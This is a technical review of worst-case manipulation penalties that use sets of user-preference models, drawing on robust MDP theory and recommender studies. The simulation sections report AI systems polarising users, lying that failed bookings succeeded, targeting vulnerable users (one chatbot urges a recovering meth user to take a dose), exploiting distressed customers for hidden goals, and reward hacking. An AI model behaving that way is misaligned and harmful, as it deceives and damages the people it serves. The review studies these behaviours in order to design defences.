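# Worst-case manipulation penalties over sets of models of how human preferences change

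## Preference-shift penalties and the user model they rely on

A preference-shift penalty reduces an AI system's reward when the system moves its users' preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. Much of the work on such penalties concerns recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, but the same concern applies to chatbots and assistants that deal with one person for months. Designers cannot observe a person's preferences directly, let alone the preferences that person would have had under different treatment, so they need a model of how preferences change. How well the penalty works depends on how accurate that model is. A worst-case manipulation penalty is a variant for designers who do not trust any single model enough to rely on it.

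"Manipulation" is a loose word here. These penalties measure how much a person's preferences change, whatever the cause, so a good teacher would receive a large penalty.

### Policies, decision processes and changing preferences

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next given what has happened so far. A recommender's policy takes the items a user has already seen and clicked, and returns the next list. The usual mathematical setting for comparing policies is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. The score of a policy π is its expected discounted return:

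$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The score depends on P as well as π, so the same policy can score well under one set of transition probabilities and badly under another. Uncertainty about P therefore makes the score uncertain.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the dynamic-reward MDP, which accounts for changes in people's preferences, whereas an ordinary MDP has a fixed reward function. It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Its transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person. The part of T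 that governs θ is a preference-dynamics model, or user model for short, which predicts how a person's preferences will change given what the AI system does.

When preferences can change, a system that maximises satisfaction can succeed either by serving the tastes a person already has or by giving them tastes that are easier to serve. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom a recommender can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which lowers the system's total by 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at plus 100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the policy with the highest total converts Bob and keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. This can happen without anyone programming the system to manipulate him, because changing his preferences is one more way to raise the total.

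Training can produce such policies in practice, at least with simulated users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a recommender trained with Q-learning consistently learned to polarise its simulated users. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error.

### Choosing a baseline

A penalty for shifting preferences has to measure the shift from some comparison point, called the baseline, and choosing one is difficult. The problem first came up in research on side effects, which tries to stop an AI agent from disturbing its surroundings while it pursues some other goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares several baselines, each of which can fail in a different way.

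The simplest baseline is the starting state. An agent penalized for every departure from that state has an incentive to block changes that would have happened without it. For example, a recommender penalized for any change from a user's initial preferences would try to keep a teenager's tastes as they were at thirteen.

An inaction baseline avoids that by comparing the world with how it would have developed if the agent had never acted. However, it can cause offsetting, where the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. In one test environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If doing so carries a penalty above zero, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline follows the agent's own policy up to the last step and substitutes inaction only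 at that step, which removes the incentive to undo earlier actions. Delayed effects then need separate treatment, by simulating forward from both the actual and baseline states.

It is not obvious what "doing nothing" means for an assistant or a recommender, so Kanwal and Tran (2026) leave the baseline policy open in *Constructive Alignment*. Minimal intervention may be the right baseline in some settings, while in education the fair comparison may be a human tutor. Their framework caps the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under the baseline, with one limit on the total and another on any single step. These caps exclude any policy that exceeds them, however useful it is, whereas a penalty allows a shift if the benefit is large enough.

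### The penalty of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues

The most developed penalty of this kind comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, who tested it on simulated users. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, the vector $u_t$, and each item of content as a vector $x_t$ of the same length. Engagement is the product of the two:

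$$\hat r_t(u_t)=u_t^{\top}x_t$$

Engagement is high when the item points in the same direction as the person's preferences. A person who cares only about cooking, with preferences (1, 0), has an engagement of 0 with a purely political item, (0, 1). If months of such items change the person's preferences to (0, 1), their engagement with the same item becomes 1.

Rather than define bad shifts, Carroll and colleagues name a few that they are willing to trust, call these "safe", and measure how far the shifts under a policy π depart from them:

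$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Both terms of the formula score the items the person picked under π. One term uses the preferences the person developed under π, the other uses the preferences they would have had under the safe shift, and the formula takes the difference. For the converted cook, each political item adds 1 to D.

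They use two safe shifts. The first is no shift, so $u^{\text{safe}}$ is the person's initial preferences $u_0$. They call this proposal very crude, since blindly optimising it would produce a system that keeps people's preferences from changing. The second is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally these would be the changes a person would go through with access to all content and the capacity to take it in. Since no such person exists to supply data, they substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random, written $u^{\text{rnd}}$. Preferences can still drift under a random feed, but no policy steers them. In the terms used in research on side effects, $u_0$ is a starting-state baseline and $u^{\text{rnd}}$ is roughly an inaction baseline.

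The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂ that the designer sets:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\big]-\nu_1 D(u^{\pi},u_0)-\nu_2 D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Because D is itself a difference of engagement terms, the expression collapses. Collect the terms and divide by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, assuming this is positive, and what remains is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}\big(u_t^{\pi}+w_1 u_0+w_2 u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big)\Big]$$

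where the new weights w₁ and w₂ are ν₁ and ν₂, each divided by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂. So the system earns points for content that suits the person as they now are, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with a random feed. In their experiments Carroll and colleagues give the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. Return to the cook, and suppose a random feed would have left their tastes alone. Engagement by itself cannot separate politics for the converted cook from cookery for the original one, since each earns 1 per step. The penalised objective gives 1 to the first and 3 to the second.

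D is negative when a policy leaves people liking their items less than they would have under the safe shift, and subtracting it then raises the score. The system still does not gain from this as long as ν₁ + ν₂ is below 1, because the lost engagement lowers the score by more than the bonus raises it. But D is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a change of taste that leaves the value of the chosen items unchanged does not affect it.

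### Where the user model enters

Platforms log what they showed and what people clicked, but not the preferences used in these formulas. Carroll and colleagues infer those preferences by training a neural network on past interactions. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences. A choice model, which is a fixed assumption about how preferences turn into clicks, then uses this distribution to predict the next click. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded clicks. To forecast the effect of a new policy, Carroll and colleagues let the policy propose a list, draw a simulated click, add both to the history, and repeat.

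The forecast supplies $u^{\pi}$, the shift the policy would cause. The baseline is also a forecast, and a harder one to make. Computing the penalty during training requires an estimate of what the user's preferences would be at that moment if a random recommender had served them from the start. Carroll and colleagues infer the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, from later behaviour, then run a version of the model forwards from there under the random policy. They point out that the training data never contain a true counterfactual, because each person saw only one feed. When the recommender trains in simulation, the clicks $x_t^{\pi}$ also come from the model, so D contains no direct measurements.

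The choice model is also a weakness. Different beliefs about a person's preferences can imply exactly the same pattern of clicks, and then it is impossible to tell from the clicks which belief is right. Carroll and colleagues assume a known choice model because they see little hope of inferring preferences without one.

This double dependence also arises in models that don't use neural networks. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design a recommender using explicit equations for how opinions change under the influence of neighbours in the social network, each user's inner beliefs, links between topics and the recommendations themselves. Their objective rewards engagement and, among other terms, penalises the squared deviation of opinions from the equilibrium that users would reach with no recommender. They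 compute that equilibrium from the same equations with the recommendation term removed. If a platform misjudged how firmly people hold to their inner beliefs, both the predicted opinions and the baseline would be wrong, and the two errors would not necessarily cancel.

### A worked example

An invented example shows this dependence. An assistant makes a single choice between doing nothing (N), making a suggestion once (A), and pushing the suggestion repeatedly (B). These actions benefit the user by 0, 3 and 5 respectively, leaving aside any change in preferences. Four user models, M1 to M4, predict how far each action would shift the user's preferences along some scale.

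| Action | Benefit | Shift under M1 | Shift under M2 | Shift under M3 | Shift under M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A: suggest once | 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B: push repeatedly | 5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 7 | 9 |

In M1, the person's preferences drift a little on their own and shift somewhat under pressure. In M2, the person moves away from whatever the assistant pushes. M3 and M4 describe suggestible people. In M4, a single suggestion adds 4 to the drift that would happen anyway, half of the 8 that repeated pushing adds.

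The baseline is the shift under N in the same model. The penalty is the absolute difference between an action's shift and that baseline, so it is positive for movement in either direction, unlike the signed D above. Its weight is 1, so a one-unit difference cancels one unit of benefit.

Suppose the designers believe M1. Doing nothing scores 0 − |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. Suggesting once (A) scores 3 − |1.0 − 0.5| = 2.5. Pushing repeatedly (B) scores 5 − |2.5 − 0.5| = 3.0, so the assistant pushes. The penalty takes 2 points off B, but B still scores highest because its extra benefit outweighs the penalty. A cap like the one Kanwal and Tran propose, set at 1 unit of shift, would have excluded B and left A as the best action.

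The margin is thin. If M1 had predicted a shift of 3.1 under B instead of 2.5, B would have scored 2.4 and the assistant would have suggested once. If the true drift under N were −0.5 instead of 0.5, A and B would each lose a point and keep their order, while N would stay at 0 because it is the baseline and so can never incur a penalty. A mistake about B's effect can therefore change how hard the assistant pushes, and a large enough mistake about the baseline can change whether it should act at all.

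### From one model to a set

Designers who cannot tell which of M1 to M4 is right could compute each action's penalty under all four models and apply the largest. An action would then look acceptable only if its benefit at least matched the penalty for the preference shift predicted by the least favourable model.

The parts of this proposal come from separate literatures. Preference-shift penalties come from research on recommenders and alignment. Robust MDP theory, an active field since the mid-2000s by Grand-Clément's account, studies policies that must do well under the worst transition probabilities in a set. Distributionally robust optimization provides ways to build sets of plausible probability distributions. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on logged data alone, have the most practical experience with limiting how much a policy relies on a learned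 model. No paper up to November 2026 appears to train a system using the full proposal, so results about one part are only indirect evidence about the combination.

Several papers use related methods for other purposes. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst-case method to choose lists of items, focusing on the lists' accuracy and diversity. *DARLR* (2025) trains a recommender offline with an uncertainty penalty on the estimated reward, not on changes in the user.

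*Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026), the closest related work, studies how to raise the average opinion in a social network by adjusting how stubborn each member is, when the members' inner opinions are known only roughly. If those opinions were known exactly, the best plan would be to give all influence to the person with the highest opinion. That plan can fail badly in the worst case, since the whole error may be in the estimate of that person's opinion, so the robust solution often spreads influence over several people. A worst-case manipulation penalty would use the same max-min logic for the opposite purpose, protecting the audience instead of keeping a campaign from falling short of its target.

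## Simulations: what a penalty based on one user model gets right and wrong

The argument for computing a penalty under many user models depends on how wrong a single model can be. The most direct evidence is from the recommender simulation that Carroll and colleagues built in 2022 to test their penalty. The penalty worked well in that simulation, but the learned user model made its largest errors on the recommenders that shifted users' preferences most.

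### A recommender with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues wrote the rules for their simulated users' behaviour, so they could compare the learned model's predictions with the truth. The model still had access only to what a platform would record.

In this world every preference and every item is a point on a circle. An item earns an engagement of 1 from a person at the same point, 0 from a person a quarter-turn away and −1 from a person on the opposite side. All the users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. A person with preferences u picks item x from a list s with probability

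$$P(x\mid s,u)\;\propto\;P(s=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^{\top}u}$$

where P(s = x) is the item's share of the list and β measures how reliably the person picks what suits them. β varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. People at 270° are the most predictable, so a recommender gets the most engagement out of them and has an incentive to move everybody there. With a random feed, most users drift the other way, towards 80°.

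The rules for how users change are ones Carroll and colleagues adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' 2021 economic theory of chosen preferences. At each step, a user tends to adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see next, while still giving weight to their current tastes. They expect the next feed to look like the most common items in the current one, so a feed full of one kind of content pulls them towards liking it.

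The data were 10,000 interaction histories, each 10 steps long. Carroll and colleagues used 7,500 to train the user model, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), and kept the rest to check it. They then trained recommenders that chose at each step among six mixes of content. Some were myopic, meaning they maximised only the immediate score. The others used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total score over the interaction.

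### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders with the true dynamics, so that errors in the user model would not affect their assessment of the penalty. Their summed metric adds engagement, fit with initial preferences and fit with random-feed preferences, which are the three terms of the penalised objective.

Without a penalty, the RL recommender reached the highest engagement, 7.49, but its summed metric was only 6.33, worse than the myopic recommender's 9.69. Its items scored −1.09 against the random-feed preferences, so it had led people to like content they would otherwise have mildly disliked. With the penalty, the RL recommender's summed metric rose to 16.05 and its engagement fell to 5.28. The rise is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained on that sum. It is more informative that the recommender kept 70% of its engagement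 in a simulation designed to reward manipulation. The penalised myopic recommender reached a summed metric of only 12.90, so planning ahead improved the metric once the penalty was added, instead of lowering it.

### Where the user model went wrong

A platform wouldn't know the true dynamics, so it would have to use the learned model to compute the penalty, and probably to train the recommender too. Carroll and colleagues tried both. The table covers only RL recommenders, and each cell gives the true value followed by the learned model's prediction.

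| Trained on | Penalty | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | No | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| True dynamics | Yes | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Learned model | No | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Learned model | Yes | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

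The learned model ranked the first two recommenders correctly, with sums of 8.91 and 14.87, but it predicted a gap of 5.96 between them when the true gap was 9.72. For the unpenalised recommender trained in simulation, it predicted 7.17 when the true value was 3.36.

The model's estimates were too high for both unpenalised recommenders, by 2.58 and 3.81, and too low for both penalised ones, by smaller amounts. Most of the error comes from the random-feed baseline. For the unpenalised recommender trained in simulation, the engagement forecast was nearly exact, while the forecast of the fit with random-feed preferences was off by 3.31. A platform could test the engagement forecast indirectly, against clicks, but not the random-feed forecast, which is a counterfactual.

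The effect on the penalty is larger than the effect on the sums. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the true dynamics, the true penalty term D from the random-feed baseline is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, but the model's estimate is 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, so the recommender that shifted people most would have received less than half the correct penalty. One plausible cause is that people's starting preferences are harder to infer the further a recommender has moved them.

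Even so, with the penalty in place, training the recommender on the learned model instead of the true dynamics lowered its true score by only 0.53, to 15.52. Under the learned model, the recommender trained on that model scored 0.28 higher than the one trained on the true dynamics. The differences are small, but optimising against a flawed model would produce a reversal in this direction.

In all of these tests, the user model had the correct choice model. In a separate test, Carroll and colleagues changed how β varied around the circle, so that the user model interpreted clicks by a wrong rule. Its preference estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, computed with full knowledge of the dynamics, though larger distortions made them worse. Wrong choice models also predicted unseen clicks less well, so designers can compare candidate models by how well they predict such clicks.

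The test was mild because the wrong rule had the same form as the right one and differed only in its values of β. It also covered only preference prediction. Carroll and colleagues did not train a penalised recommender with the wrong rule, so nobody knows how much the error would have grown once a recommender could exploit it.

### Why a correct ranking gives little protection

Ranking policies and training them require different things from a user model. A ranking test compares a few policies chosen in advance, while training searches an enormous number of policies for the highest score. A policy can score high either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

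Suppose that, in the worked example, M1 is exactly right about doing nothing, suggesting once and pushing repeatedly. The assistant then gets a fourth action, C, a suggestion timed for when the user is upset, with a benefit of 5.5. M1 predicts that C will cause a shift of 1.0, which gives a penalty of 0.5 and a score of 5.0, the best of the four. If the true shift is 9, the penalty should be 8.5 and the score −3.0, the worst of the four. Testing M1 on the first three actions would have revealed no errors, and the assistant would still have chosen C.

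In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the true return. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The theorem is about wrong rewards, not wrong dynamics, so it applies here only by analogy. But a comparison of four recommenders tests a finite set of policies, and training searches a vastly larger set.

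A positive correlation between a proxy and the true reward is also weak protection against reward hacking, in which agents pursue the proxy at the expense of the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports reward hacking even where the two were significantly positively correlated. Only one of the four environments tested showed a negative correlation.

For learned simulators, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, trace the problem to the training objective. Developers train a simulator to predict well on average, whereas the value of a policy depends on accuracy in the situations that this policy brings about. A simulator can be 99% accurate and still fail on one transition that an RL agent learns to visit again and again. Their remedy is to choose the simulator $\widehat M$ whose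 worst error about the value V of any policy π, compared with the real world M, is smallest:

$$\min_{\widehat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|$$

On continuous-control tasks, this remedy cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The drawback of applying it to people is that measuring the gap requires real-world data, so somebody would have to test the policies whose effects the model predicts worst on real users.

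The same failure appears when a language model plays the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents whose training reward kept rising while their true competence at the tasks fell, after training with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied. Their competence did not decline when the simulator's replies were more varied. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent for the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. This resembles a worst-case penalty, although the uncertainty is about the reward rather than the person.

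### Targeting a manipulable minority

A user model can also be right about most people and wrong about the few who are easiest to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot can learn to single out such people. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, and in most settings a second copy of the same model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best and worst sixteenths of the conversations then served as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples for the next round of training.

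Williams and colleagues call users gameable if an AI can get positive feedback from them through harmful means. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant, for example, learned to tell people that failed bookings had gone through.

A second experiment, with a therapy chatbot, included two kinds of users. Gameable users rated a reply highly if it endorsed what they wanted to do, such as drinking or gambling, and the others did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one run with 10% gameable users, a man three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. When his profile describes him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot urges him to take the drug. When the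 profile describes him as open to other ways of handling stress, the chatbot praises his three days and offers to help him plan the week without the drug.

In runs where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the profile's description of dependence or gullibility with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original description. When the opening messages were identical, it had to identify gameable users through conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with other users.

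General benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored no differently on them from the original model. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking.

Williams and colleagues did not use a preference-shift penalty, and their chatbots exploited flawed feedback without necessarily changing anybody's preferences. The link to penalties is an inference. A system that can learn which users to flatter for more reward can probably also learn which users' preferences to shift for the same purpose.

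### How a penalty for the average user misses them

Suppose that 98 of every 100 users respond as M1 predicts and the other two, who are more suggestible, respond as M4 predicts. Pushing repeatedly moves the first group 2 units beyond the baseline and the second group 8 units, so the average is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 8 = 2.12. A penalty based on the average user subtracts 2.12 for pushing anyone. Pushing a suggestible person therefore scores 5 − 2.12 = 2.88, when the correct score is 5 − 8 = −3. An assistant that can recognise suggestible people then has no incentive to avoid pushing them. If they also bring in more reward than other people, it has an incentive to seek them out.

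The protection fails when the penalty is based on the assumption that everybody responds the same way, or when designers limit the average shift. The small size of the group does not by itself cause the failure. If designers computed the correct penalty for each person and then averaged, pushing the two suggestible users would add 0.16 to the average penalty but only 0.10 to the average benefit, so training would still favour leaving them alone. A cap of 1 on the average shift would not protect them, because pushing only those two users would cause an average shift of just 0.16 beyond the baseline.

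The user model of Carroll and colleagues uses each person's history, so in principle it could learn that some people are easier to influence than others. Their simulation did not test this, because all its users changed by the same rule and were equally open to change. If 2% of users had been easier to influence, they would have supplied about 150 of the 7,500 training histories, and a model could have been badly wrong about them while still predicting well on average.

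### Follow-ups from 2026

Later experiments found targeting in many more models, but the pattern is not easy to predict. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users became. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in general advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

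Part of the reversal came from framing. When the prompt cast the advice chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer exploited people more than smaller ones did. Larger models also seemed better at noticing a validation-seeking tone, which was the only sign of a gameable user in the original advice setting. The models' replies before training gave little indication of which models would go wrong. Testing one system in one setting is therefore poor evidence about other systems or settings.

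Assistants can target vulnerable users without being trained on user feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 assistants a hidden business goal in their instructions, such as getting an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen of them pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. Among the nine open models, an openly worded instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said that money was tight than for those who said it was no issue, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

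For customers who admitted knowing little, the effect was reversed (−3.4 points), so a designer's guess about who is at risk can be wrong. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained to spot exploitative replies also did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data. A user model trained without examples of some type of person may well have the same weakness.

### Simulated users and real people

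The experiments of Carroll and colleagues, Williams and colleagues and Eshuijs and colleagues relied on simulated people. Language models played the users in the two chatbot studies, and they do not imitate people very well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. On an index from 0 to 100 that measures resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, lacked realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than real users did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between 24 simulators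 and the range of real users' behaviour in coding and writing tasks.

For a preference-shift penalty, the sameness of simulated users is probably the worst of these faults. The most important users for such a penalty are unusual ones, such as those who give way after a single suggestion (M4) or who move away from whatever the assistant pushes (M2). A simulator that mostly produces agreeable, similar users will tend to leave both out. These comparisons measured how people converse and rate an agent, not how their preferences change, so the size of the error for preference change is unknown.

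A simulation can show that a penalty works if people change in the assumed way, but not whether they do change that way or how many are easy to influence. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% in their work rather than estimating how many such people exist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences will change in more complex ways than their simulated ones, and that they designed their simulation so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

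Experiments with real participants can supply some of what is missing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in beliefs and behaviour among people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, across public policy, finance and health. Jiang and colleagues report that it had 10,101 participants and cite the finding that a model's propensity to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it manipulates. They also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful, so satisfaction scores would not have exposed the problem. Such experiments can compare people who met a manipulative adviser with people who did not, but no participant goes through both conditions, so the adviser's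 effect on any one person remains an estimate.

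## Theory: taking the penalty at its worst over a set of user models

Designers have to define the worst-case penalty precisely before they can train a system on it. The user models they treat as plausible form the ambiguity set, which robust MDP papers also call an uncertainty set.

### Three versions of the objective

Let $\mathcal M$ be the ambiguity set and M any model in it. For a policy π, each model predicts a benefit $B_M(\pi)$ and a shift in the user's preferences $S_M(\pi)$. If π₀ is the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the penalty under M and the worst-case penalty are

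$$D_M(\pi)=\big|S_M(\pi)-S_M(\pi_0)\big|,\qquad D_{\max}(\pi)=\max_{M\in\mathcal M}D_M(\pi)$$

Designers can put this into an objective in at least three ways. The penalty-only version takes the benefit from a single best-guess model, the nominal model M₀, and goes to the worst case only for the shift. With λ as the weight of the penalty, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[B_{M_0}(\pi)-\lambda\max_{M\in\mathcal M}D_M(\pi)\Big]$$

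The joint version requires one model to supply both the benefit and the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\big[B_M(\pi)-\lambda D_M(\pi)\big]$$

The cap version has no penalty weight. It forbids any policy whose influence exceeds a limit b under any model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;B_{M_0}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_M(\pi)\le b\ \text{ for every } M\in\mathcal M$$

This last problem is close to the robust constrained MDP in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), except that the paper's version also takes the objective at its worst case.

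With M1, M2 and M3 in the set and a penalty weight of 1, the assistant in the worked example makes a single suggestion, whereas with M1 alone it would have pushed repeatedly. A single suggestion (A) carries penalties of 0.5 under M1, 0.5 under M2 and 1.5 under M3, so it scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Pushing repeatedly (B) carries penalties of 2, 2 and 6, so it scores 5 − 6 = −1. Doing nothing (N) scores 0. The scores for A and B both use the penalty under M3, which is the largest because M3 describes the most suggestible person in the set. A cap of 1 would be stricter than the penalty here. It allows a single suggestion under M1 alone, but with M3 in the set it allows only doing nothing.

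The penalty-only and joint versions agree in that example because the benefits are the same under every model, but they can disagree when the benefits differ. Suppose a single suggestion is worth 1 under M1 and M2 but 4 under M3, because suggestible people follow the advice and gain from it. In the joint version, the suggestion nets 0.5 under M1 and M2 and 2.5 under M3. The score is the lowest of these, 0.5, so the assistant makes the suggestion. The penalty-only version, with M1 as the nominal model, subtracts M3's penalty of 1.5 from M1's benefit of 1. The score is −0.5, so the assistant stays silent, although no model predicts both a benefit that small and a shift that large.

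That seems to favour the joint version, but there a large predicted benefit can offset a large predicted shift. If the benefit is satisfaction as judged by the tastes a person ends up with, the models in which manipulation works best also predict the most satisfied users, so Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist, would count as a success. The joint version is safe only if the system cannot raise the measured benefit by changing the person.

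### Each model needs its own baseline

Both terms of $D_M$ must come from the same model. A designer could easily break this rule by accident, for example by estimating the induced shift with one set of models and the natural drift with another, then combining the worst ends of the two ranges. The table shows how the worked example changes if the baseline may come from a different model than the shift.

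| Action | Benefit | Worst penalty, own baseline | Score | Worst penalty, mixed baselines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A: suggest once | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B: push repeatedly | 5 | 6 | −1 | 7 | −2 |

Doing nothing now receives a penalty of 1, because M3 predicts that people drift by 1 on their own, while M2 predicts no drift. This penalty reflects only the difference between the two predictions, which the assistant cannot influence. For a single suggestion, the mixed penalty compares M3's shift of 2.5 with M2's baseline of 0.

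A single suggestion still scores highest, and it beats doing nothing by 1.5 either way. But a score of zero no longer marks a policy that leaves people alone, and a cap below 1 would forbid every action, including doing nothing. When each model supplies its own baseline, π₀ has a penalty of zero under every model, so the cap version always permits at least one policy.

### Following two users at once

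Most systems act many times, and the algorithms for robust MDPs need a reward that accrues step by step. A comparison between what happened to a person and what would have happened can be written as such a reward if the model tracks two copies of the user side by side.

Let $x_t$ be the actual user's situation and cognitive state at time t, and $x^0_t$ the same for a baseline user who started out identical. The actual user receives the system's action $a_t$ and the baseline user receives the baseline action $a^0_t$, such as a randomly chosen item. Both respond according to the same model M:

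$$x_{t+1}\sim T_M(\cdot\mid x_t,a_t),\qquad x^0_{t+1}\sim T_M(\cdot\mid x^0_t,a^0_t)$$

Treat the pair $(x_t,x^0_t)$ as a single state. The system's reward at each step is then the benefit minus λ times the distance between the two copies:

$$r(x_t,a_t)-\lambda\, d(x_t,x^0_t)$$

The discounted sum of these rewards is an ordinary return, and each user model becomes one transition function for the pair. Carroll and colleagues' penalty D is already this kind of sum over steps. A shift in the first week that persists for a year therefore adds far more to the penalty than the same shift in the last week.

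The penalty depends on whether the two copies share the same randomness. Suppose people's tastes move by +1 or −1 at random each step, whatever the system does. If each copy's move is drawn separately, then after one step the copies agree half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so doing nothing has an average penalty of 1. If both copies use the same draw, the penalty is 0. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers. Real data cannot show how the unobserved copy would have moved, so the shared draw is an assumption of the model.

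The theory below assumes that the policy observes the current state, but the cognitive states of both copies are hidden. In practice the policy would have to choose actions from the interaction history, which makes the problem harder than an ordinary robust MDP.

### The robust Bellman equation

Dynamic programming finds good policies by working out how valuable each state is. The value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The robust version adds an imaginary adversary who, after seeing the policy, picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most. In the notation of Grand-Clément, where $\mathcal P$ is the set of possible transition probabilities and π(s,a) is the chance that the policy takes action a in state s, the robust Bellman equation is

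$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\,\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,P(s,a)^{\top}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma v\big)$$

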